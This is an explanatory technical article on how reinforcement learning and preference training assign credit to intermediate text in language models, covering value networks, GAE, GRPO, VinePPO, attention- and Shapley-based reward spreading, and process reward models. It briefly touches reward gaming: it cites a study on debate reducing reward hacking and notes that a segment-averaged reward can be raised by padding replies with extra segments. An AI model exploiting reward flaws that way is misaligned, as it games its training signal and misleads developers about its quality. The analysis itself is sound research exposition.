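# How reward models and direct preference optimisation assign credit to intermediate text

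## Background: text whose worth depends on what comes after it

Large language models generate text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict existing text, then usually train it further on its own output, using some signal of how good that output was. The signal tends to come late, when a program checks the final answer or a person compares two finished replies, and often nobody grades the working that led there. That working is intermediate text, meaning generated text that is not the final output and whose worth depends on what someone writes or does after it. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a sequence contributed to its final outcome. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961.

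Two families of training methods handle the problem differently. One uses comparisons to train a reward model, which gives text a numeric score. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained produces many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model.

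### A reasoning step, a speech and a caption

A model working on a competition mathematics problem might write "suppose n is even" partway through. This line isn't an answer, so it can't be marked right or wrong as one. It may lead to a short proof or a page of dead ends, or the model may drop it two lines later. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the average output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If only the final answer is rewarded, that single reward is the only feedback on all of those tokens.

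In debate training, two copies of a model argue against each other before a weaker or less informed judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, ran such debates on questions about short stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The judge read four speeches, two from each side, before picking a winner and stating its confidence, so an opening speech had no score when the model wrote it. Arnesen and colleagues defined the speech's reward as the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's position at the end of the debate, which they estimated by playing the debate out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a Gemini model solve a mathematics problem and another criticise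 the solution. The judge again ruled after the exchange, and in the version where the solver added a rebuttal, the rebuttal and the original solution got the same reward.

Text written for an image generator is perhaps the clearest case, because its value depends on the image it produces. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to turn short requests into fuller prompts for a fixed image generator. The reward came mostly from the resulting picture, with small checks on format and length. Fluent, detailed prose is a poor guide to what the picture will look like. When GPT-4 rewrote the requests for the image model FLUX, the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.51, but the score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 0.75 to 0.68. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also renders each candidate prompt with a frozen generator, scores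 the image, and assigns that one score to the whole prompt. *CycleCap* (2026) instead has a model describe an existing picture, and the training signal is how well the original can be rebuilt from the description.

### Policy, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A trajectory is one complete sampled sequence, from the prompt to the final output, and the reward $R$ is the number assigned to that trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Sun (2023) treats the state $s$ as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a$ as the next token, and the next state as the old text with that token added. One can also treat a whole step, plan or speech as a single action if what happens inside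 it is not of interest.

The value of a state is the expected final reward from that point. The advantage of an action is how much it raises or lowers the value compared with the average alternative there:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid s,a],\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

$Q$ is the expected reward once the action is fixed. (Textbook versions also discount later rewards, which is unnecessary when the only reward comes at the end.) The superscript $\pi$ is needed because a value always depends on how the policy continues the text. A half-finished proof, for example, is worth more if the policy can finish it.

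### A worked example: plan A and plan B

Suppose a model writes a plan and then an answer. It writes plan A or plan B with probability 1/2 each. The answer is right with probability 0.8 after plan A and 0.5 after plan B. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.

Before the model writes anything, the expected reward is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5=0.65$. Plan A raises it to 0.8, so its advantage is $0.8-0.65=+0.15$. Plan B lowers it to 0.5, an advantage of $-0.15$. A right answer then raises the expected reward to 1, a gain of $1-0.8=0.2$ after plan A and $1-0.5=0.5$ after plan B.

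| Trajectory | Probability | Value at start | Advantage of plan | Advantage of answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right answer | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Plan A, wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.65 | +0.15 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Plan B, right answer | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.50 | 1 |
| Plan B, wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.50 | 0 |

Each row adds up: starting value plus the two advantages equals the reward. This is no accident of the numbers. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive the general identity

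$$R=V^\pi(s_0)+\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t),$$

which holds whenever the action alone fixes the next state. Each advantage is then the value after the action minus the value before it, so all the values in the middle cancel.

The right answer gets more credit after plan B than after plan A, even if the two answers are identical. It was less likely after plan B, so writing it raised the chance of success by more.

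The advantages also change when the policy does. If further training made the model right 90% of the time after plan B, the starting value would rise to 0.85. Plan A's advantage would fall to $-0.05$ and plan B's would rise to $+0.05$, even though the text of both plans stayed the same.

### What "good step" can mean

People who call a step good may mean that it is correct in itself. For example, the algebra follows, the quotation is accurate, or the caption describes what the user asked for. A competent reader can check this without seeing the rest of the trajectory.

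They may instead mean that the step is likely to lead to success, so the value after it is high. This can differ from whether the step is correct. Plan B might be a valid method that the model tends to get wrong, and plan A a poorly justified shortcut that usually gives the right number.

Or they may mean that the step is causally responsible for success, so the outcome would have been worse with something else in its place. A high value doesn't establish this. For example, a model might get an easy sum right 95% of the time and open its answer with "Let me think about this". If the chance of success after that opening is still 95%, the opening has a high value but an advantage of zero.

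Papers do not always distinguish between predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution. Math-Shepherd, an early method for labelling reasoning steps automatically, samples several continuations from a step and labels the step "correct" if enough of them reach the right answer. Going by Zhang's description, this label measures the likelihood of success, even though it is called correctness. A later method, SPRO, deletes a step and records how far the probability of a correct answer falls, which is closer to measuring causal contribution. Zhang argues against combining the three into one unspecified number called credit. This advice is sound because a training method can raise one of them without changing the others.

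The causal meaning also needs a comparison before it has a number at all. Zhang defines it as the difference in expected reward between continuing with the actual step and continuing with a substitute, from the same state and under the same rules for what follows. In the worked example, plan A is worth 0.15 against a fresh draw from the policy, which would be plan A again half the time. Against plan B it is worth 0.30. Both figures are right answers, to different questions. (Logged text alone does not always suffice to recover either, a limit that bears on reward noise.)

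### The policy's own sampling, and everything else

In the plan example, all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The model samples a plan, then an answer, and a fixed rule marks the answer. Randomness can also come from outside the model, such as from a web page that fails to load, an opponent's speech, or a second model that reads the plan and writes the answer.

Pan and Schölkopf illustrate outside chance with a lottery. Two people each pick numbers, and one wins. The winner's choice preceded the prize, but both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference between them is luck. To account for it they add a second term to the identity. Writing $L$ for luck,

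$$R=V^\pi(s_0)+\sum_t\big(A^\pi(s_t,a_t)+L_t\big),\qquad L_t=V^\pi(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

$L_t$ is the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the average value of the states $s'$ that could have followed the same action. It is zero within a single uninterrupted reply, because appending a token has only one possible result.

If a different model writes the answer in the worked example, with the same success rates, the plans keep their advantages of $+0.15$ and $-0.15$. The 0.2 and the 0.5 also keep their size, but they move from the $A$ column to the $L$ column because the trained model no longer writes the answer. Variation in the outcome caused by text or events that the trained model did not produce is called transition noise. Training could directly raise the 0.5 success rate after plan B when the trained model wrote its own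 answers, but now it can only change the plans.

Researchers do not always model this noise, even where it is plainly present. Wu and colleagues treat the step from prompt to image as deterministic. Diffusion image generators start from random noise, so this assumption holds only if the noise is fixed; otherwise, the same prompt can yield both good and bad images. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) models the process more faithfully by defining a prompt's reward as an expectation over the images the generator might produce from it.

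The grader's verdict can also be random. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times on each exchange and use the average, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. Averaging reduces the variation between verdicts on the same exchange, but not the variation that comes from which critique the opponent happened to write.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A checker can supply $R$ for a mathematics problem. For most writing no checker exists, and developers collect preference pairs instead: two texts for the same prompt, one labelled better. To get from labels to numbers they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every text $y$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$ given the prompt $x$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

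$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences count. Add 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt and the predicted preferences stay exactly as they were, so comparisons can never fix a reward's absolute level.

Maximising a learned reward without restraint is risky, because the reward is accurate only for text resembling the text it was fitted on. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

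$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this term keeps the policy close to the reference.

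The older way to optimise this objective has two stages, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes before proposing a new method. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, which is often the starting language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They do this by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over pairs with a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$. Then the policy generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the replies that scored well after subtracting the penalty. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

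DPO skips the separate reward model and the sampling during training. It relies on a mathematical link between a reward and the policy that is optimal for it, which allows $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ to stand in for the reward. This quantity is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

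Each update raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

In their standard form, reward models and direct preference optimisation both start from labels on whole texts. In 2023, Sun listed this among the things to improve, noting that because human preferences cover entire responses, the reward model can compare only entire responses, and how to credit the parts remains open. In the worked example, if we draw one trajectory that uses plan A and one that uses plan B, then one time in ten plan A ends in a wrong answer and plan B in a right one. An annotator who goes by the answers will then prefer the second trajectory, so plan B is part of the preferred text even though choosing it lowered the chance of success.

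## How a learned reward reaches earlier text through reinforcement learning

Developers train a reward model using one score per text, which they read from the network's output layer at the last token, after the network has processed the whole text. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore depends only on the final scores of the preferred and rejected texts. The same layer would also output a score at any earlier token, but the loss doesn't depend on it. Two reward models that give the same scores to all finished replies have the same loss, even if their scores differ on every half-finished reply.

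In the plan example, such a model could output 3 after plan A and −2 after plan B, or the other way round. The actual numbers won't be arbitrary, because the network uses the same weights at every position. But training doesn't compare them with any target, so how well they track quality has to be measured.

Reinforcement learning in its usual form ignores these earlier numbers. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write the standard reward at position $t$ as

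$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r_\phi(x,y),$$

where $T$ is the last position and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The first term is the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It falls on every token, but it carries no information about whether the reply will turn out well. A 500-token reply therefore has one informative reward, at token 500.

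Training then moves the policy along the gradient

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

$\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. Training makes token $a_t$ more likely in that context if $\hat A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. How the advantage is estimated determines how much credit the earlier text gets.

### A learned value network

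PPO trains a second network, the value network $\hat V$, alongside the policy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues describe the usual method in *VinePPO* (2024). Developers copy the starting model or the reward model, add a layer that outputs a number, and train the network to predict the reward each trajectory went on to receive. The loss is the squared error $(\hat V(s_t)-G_t)^2$, where $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from position $t$ to the end. Unlike the reward model, the value network learns from unfinished text, with the eventual reward as the label at every position.

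The change in estimated value when the policy adds a token is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that position. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds up these changes with shrinking weights. Without discounting it is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

At $\lambda=0$, a token gets credit only for its own change in value. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves $\hat A_t=G_t-\hat V(s_t)$.

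In the plan example, if the plan and the answer are one action each and there is no drift penalty, an exact value network gives 0.65 at the start, 0.8 after plan A and 0.5 after plan B. At $\lambda=0$, plan A gets $+0.15$ whatever answer follows. At $\lambda=1$, it gets $1-0.65=+0.35$ before a right answer and $-0.65$ before a wrong one, which still averages $+0.15$.

Now suppose the value network wrongly gives 0.65 after both plans. At $\lambda=0$ each plan gets an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing about which to choose. At $\lambda=1$ the plans' advantages don't change, because the faulty middle value cancels. A low $\lambda$ removes the random variation in the later text from the plan's credit, but makes that credit depend on the value network's accuracy.

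The parameter $\lambda$ also limits how far back the final reward directly affects credit. At $\lambda=0.95$, the change in value at the last token has a weight of 0.28 in the credit for a token 25 places earlier, and about 0.0005 for a token 150 places earlier. In a long reply, an early token's credit therefore depends almost entirely on the value network.

### One advantage for every token

A simpler option is to give every token in the reply the same advantage. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, uses $R-b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the running average of past rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples $G$ replies to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

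$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other $G-1$ replies and doesn't divide by $\sigma$. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that GRPO's baseline includes the reply's own reward, which biases the gradient. For the mean alone the effect is just a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by $\sigma$ matters more, since it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right.

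Suppose a group of four replies contains one right and one wrong answer for each of two plans, A and B. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right replies get $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$. Each plan gets $+1$ once and $-1$ once, so the policy learns nothing from this group about which plan is better. If right answers follow plan A more often than plan B, plan A gets the higher average over many groups.

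The table below gives the credit for the plan and then for the answer. The value-network columns assume exact values, and the last column uses a baseline of 0.65 without dividing by $\sigma$.

| Trajectory | Value network, λ = 0 | Value network, λ = 1 | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right answer | +0.15, +0.20 | +0.35, +0.20 | +0.35, +0.35 |
| Plan A, wrong answer | +0.15, −0.80 | −0.65, −0.80 | −0.65, −0.65 |
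| Plan B, right answer | −0.15, +0.50 | +0.35, +0.50 | +0.35, +0.35 |
| Plan B, wrong answer | −0.15, −0.50 | −0.65, −0.50 | −0.65, −0.65 |

When trajectories are weighted by how often they occur, plan A's credit averages $+0.15$ and plan B's averages $-0.15$ in every column. A shared advantage therefore gives each plan the right credit on average, but the credit is noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.4 for plan A and 0.5 for plan B, while the true gap between the plans is 0.3. It takes about 18 attempts with each plan before that gap is twice its standard error.

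### Fresh rollouts from intermediate points

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the value network with direct sampling. The state in text generation is only text, so one can feed any unfinished reply back to the policy and let it continue. From each intermediate point VinePPO samples $K$ new rollouts $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, grades them and takes the average:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s_{t+1})-\hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s_t).$$

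Kazemnejad and colleagues use these rollouts only to estimate values, not to train the policy, and by default sample $K=9$ for each estimate. To save computation, they split each solution into reasoning steps and give all the tokens in a step the same advantage.

If six of nine rollouts from the start and seven of nine from the end of plan A succeed, the estimated advantage is $7/9-6/9=+0.11$. This estimate is correct on average, and the eighteen extra rollouts roughly halve the standard error, from 0.4 for plan A under a shared advantage to about 0.21.

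One problem in the paper defines $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model set out to find $f(4)$ when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$, and that step got an advantage of $-0.6$. In another solution, the model combined $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ into one fraction, and two correct, routine lines got advantages of $-0.3$ and $+0.4$. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that neither line is meaningfully wrong or insightful. With nine rollouts per point, chance alone could produce swings nearly as large as these.

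### How value networks compared with rollouts in 2024

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's value network had learned the correct values. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and replies capped at 1,024 tokens. They calculated a reference value for each intermediate point by averaging the results of 256 rollouts from that point.

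For the 7B model on MATH, a value estimate counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the reference. The value network's accuracy started low and climbed to about 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%, which looks like a modest gap. VinePPO's estimates came from nine rollouts, so they could only be multiples of one ninth. When the reference was 0.5, the nearest possible estimates were 0.44 and 0.56, and both counted as wrong. VinePPO's high score must therefore come largely from points where success was nearly certain or nearly impossible.

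The ranking test is stronger evidence against value networks. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the value network stayed near that level for most of training, while VinePPO picked the best step with high accuracy throughout. The value network's errors were also larger at later steps in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that this is because openings resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory there, whereas later steps vary more.

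A developer watching the usual diagnostics would not have noticed the problem, because the value networks had an explained variance (the share of variation in the reference values that the estimates account for) of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally counts as healthy. Credit assignment requires a network to distinguish better next steps from worse ones, but a network can get such a score just by separating easy problems from hard ones.

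VinePPO, which replaces the value network, had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both models and both datasets, with a wider gap on the harder MATH problems. Each training step took 380 seconds against PPO's 80 for the 1.1B model, and 583 against 312 for the 7B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy in about a third of the time with the 1.1B model, using 9 times fewer gradient steps, and in about two thirds of the time with the 7B model, using 2.8 times fewer. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy each time.

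Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO worked best at $\lambda=1$. At that setting, an inaccurate value network leaves noise in the gradient but doesn't bias it. VinePPO's gain over PPO therefore probably came from less noisy credit, which would also explain why more rollouts helped.

### What later work kept and changed

VinePPO's models are small and its replies short by the standards of 2026, and rollouts take a lot of compute when replies are long. DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens. Scoring one solution of that length at 100 steps, with nine rollouts per step, would require 900 extra continuations. These would average perhaps half the solution's length, for a total of about ten million tokens.

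Later methods still use rollouts, but more sparingly. According to Zhang, SPO (2025) splits a solution only where the reasoning moves to a new subproblem and estimates one advantage per segment. TEMPO (2025) branches at points where the solution could have gone differently, then passes the results of the branches back up the tree. Neither trains a value network. Other methods keep learned values but apply them to coarser units. AgentPRM, for example, uses GAE on whole turns of an agent's work.

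A 2026 result by Matteson, which Zhang reports, qualifies the claim that rollout estimates are unbiased. Feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the exact internal state it had while writing, and this can add noise to the credit for individual tokens. The estimate is unbiased only for the way of continuing that one actually samples from. (Zhang also gives VinePPO's advantage as the final reward minus the rollout value, when the paper uses the difference between two rollout values, so the survey's short summaries of other methods deserve some caution.)

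The success of a method without a value network doesn't show that value networks rank steps badly. The near-chance ranking was found in small models and short mathematical solutions, and a larger value network with more data might do better. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write its long solutions with GRPO, using the same advantage for every token in a solution, so learning to reason at length evidently doesn't require fine-grained credit. R1's success doesn't show whether fine-grained credit would have reduced the compute it needed.

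### The case for treating the whole reply as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that training on human preferences does not require modelling partial sequences. The reward model scores only the finished reply, and appending a token has only one possible result, so the entire reply can be treated as a single action with a single reward, as in a bandit problem. The value network exists to reduce noise, which they argued is a smaller problem here than in other uses of reinforcement learning. Training starts from a capable model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so wildly varying updates are unlikely. They concluded that the reduction in noise does not justify the added bias.

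They tested the trade by running PPO at four settings of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at 1 and fell with each step down, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They also compared methods on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), with GPT-4 judging each output against the dataset's own text. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Uses values of partial text | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
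|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline at each token | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE and the policy gradient with a learned baseline make the fairest comparison, because they differ mainly in whether the baseline depends on the partial text. REINFORCE leads by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. This supports the claim that partial text adds nothing here, but not that using it in the baseline does much harm. RLOO's larger lead comes partly from its four samples per prompt. PPO's 32.0 with Llama is weak evidence about value networks, because that model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests the run had gone wrong in some other way.

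Kazemnejad and colleagues, like Ahmadian and colleagues, got their best PPO runs at $\lambda=1$, the setting that relies least on learned values of intermediate text. Both results fit with value networks being poor at scoring such text. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that one can drop those values, but Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded that one should estimate them properly.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Ahmadian and colleagues measured Llama replies that averaged between 39 and 104 tokens, excluding PPO's. Preferences for summaries and helpful replies also tend to depend on qualities of the whole text, such as tone and coverage, so giving every token the same credit is a tolerable approximation. A solution to a competition maths problem can be ten times as long and fail because of one step. VinePPO's advantage over RLOO and GRPO was larger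 on MATH than on GSM8K, as we would expect if the tasks explain the disagreement. Neither paper tests preference training on long writing, where a plan at the start might shape several thousand words.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how text length affects training. They used PPO to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews within set length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With the whole reward at the end, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and more runs failed. Spreading the same reward evenly over the tokens kept training stable at every length, although an even spread contains no information about which tokens were good. One likely reason is that when the reward arrives in small portions along the way, an early token's credit depends less on a chain of accurate value estimates.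 This dependence is a weakness of PPO with a value network, and methods such as RLOO don't have it.

### Spreading the final score by attention

Chan and colleagues went on to look for a more informative way to divide the score. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much the representation at one token draws on each of the others. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses at the final token, averages them over its attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the generated text. If token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, its reward is

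$$\hat R_t=b\,\alpha_t\,r_\phi(x,y)+(1-b)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r_\phi(x,y),$$

where $b$ sets how much of the score to spread. The total doesn't change, and the weights come almost free because the reward model computes them anyway.

| Task, average reward during training | Score at the end | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J 6B) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
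| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA 7B) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached the best reward of standard training in fewer than half the steps. On summarisation, the methods' results were within each other's margins of error. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred ABC's replies 69% of the time over those of the model rewarded only at the end. Spreading the reward evenly across tokens gave a gain of 0.66 in dialogue, compared with 0.77 for ABC, so most of the improvement there came from giving rewards along the way rather than from choosing which tokens received more.

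Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward of the same sign. In a good reply with one bad sentence, ABC rewards that sentence too.

Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged by treating it as potential-based shaping. This established technique adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each reward, for some function $\Phi$ of the state, and all but the first and last terms cancel over the trajectory. $\Phi$ may depend only on the text so far, but ABC's score and attention weights both come from the finished reply. Suppose one ending gives a total score of 1.0 and receives 20% of the attention, while another gives 0.6 and receives 60%. If ABC spreads the whole score, the endings' own tokens receive 0.2 and 0.36. PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onwards, so it would favour the worse ending. Keeping half the score at the end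 would restore the right order in this case.

### Spreading it by Shapley values

Cao and colleagues divide the score with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. The players here are $N$ pieces of the reply, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any subset $S$ of the pieces, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the reply with every other piece blanked out. Piece $i$ then receives

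$$\mathrm{SV}_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

which is the average rise in score when one adds piece $i$, over all the orders in which one could add the pieces. The shares sum to the full score, and unlike attention weights they can be negative. In a review that called some scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" before praising the film, the word "disturbing" got a share of −0.5 and "powerful" one of +2.2.

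An exact calculation needs a score for all $2^N$ subsets. The method, SCAR, groups the pieces by sentence structure and treats distant groups as blocks, so the computation grows with $N^2$. On the film reviews, SCAR's average test reward was 9.27, against 6.86 when the score was given at the end and 7.73 when it was spread evenly. In the same order, the figures were 4.35, 1.60 and 1.68 for summaries, and 7.31, 6.93 and 6.17 for helpful replies. Automatic judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those of standard training 61.2% of the time and its helpful replies 56.3% of the time. Against ABC, the rates were 60.3% and 54.9%. When Cao and colleagues took graphics-processor time into account on the summaries, with one run per method, SCAR did worse than ABC if the pieces were single tokens and better if they were phrases.

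For dialogue, Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' implementation, with the same family of 7B policy and the same source for a 3B reward model. Yet Chan and colleagues found that spreading the score evenly raised the reward from 5.78 to 6.44, while Cao and colleagues found that it lowered the reward from 6.93 to 6.17. One paper averages the reward over training and the other measures it on the finished policy, which may explain some of the difference. Still, this reversal between such similar set-ups is a reason to treat gains of half a point with caution.

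SCAR also relies on the reward model to score partial text, which the model wasn't trained to do. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that it can do so meaningfully, but a reply with blanks in it is even less like the model's training data than one that stops early. The method doesn't suit a checker that evaluates only the final answer.

Shapley shares also don't credit text for making a good continuation more likely, as the plan example shows. Suppose the reward model relies mostly on the answer, and scores the plan and right answer together at 1.0, the right answer alone at 0.9 and the plan alone at 0.1. The plan's Shapley share is then 0.1 and the answer's is 0.9, whether the plan was A or B. Plan A is better because right answers follow it more often, but this affects only how often the answer earns its 0.9. PPO still has to pass that credit back to the plan through the same value network.

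### Learning a score for each segment

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, change how developers fit the reward model in the first place. They start a new segment wherever the starting model is unsure what comes next, meaning that the entropy of its next-token prediction exceeds a cutoff. The idea is that the words inside a phrase are fairly predictable and the start of a new phrase is less so. The reward model scores each of the $T$ segments in its context, and the average of those scores takes the place of the single final number in the Bradley-Terry loss:

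$$e_\phi(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

The loss now depends on scores throughout the reply, while the labels still compare whole replies.

Before PPO uses a segment's score, Yin and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, each fitted as a linear function of the logarithm of the segment's relative position in the reply. They then divide the score evenly among the segment's tokens, of which there can be around twenty. They report competitive gains over both whole-reply and token-level rewards on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use automatic judges. However, the reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, while PPO maximises their sum, so adding more above-average segments can increase a reply's total reward.

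The new loss also doesn't determine how the score is divided between segments. In a reply made of a plan and an answer, it constrains only the average of the two scores. Adding 0.3 to the score of plan A and subtracting 0.3 from every answer that follows it leaves the loss unchanged. PPO would have the same best policy with either set of scores, because the changes cancel over the reply. But whole-reply labels, however many there are, don't constrain the plan's immediate reward, which is meant to leave the value network less to estimate.

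## Reward models that score each step

Developers can train a reward model to score a plan or a reasoning step by labelling the step itself. A process reward model scores each step as well as the finished output. Developers split a solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and train a network to output, at the last token of each step, a number that matches the step's label. One pass over a solution then scores every step. The network reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on anything written later.

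The meaning of a step's score depends on the labels used to train the reward model. Developers have taken these labels from human judges, from the share of rollouts that succeed, and from changes in that share.

### Labels from human judges

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and reasonable, while neutral steps might be subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained the reward model only on labels up to the first mistake in each solution, so its training data included no labelled good steps after a bad one.

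A reward model trained this way estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these step scores to estimate the probability that the whole solution is correct. For each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% using a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% using majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the step scores only to choose between finished solutions, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

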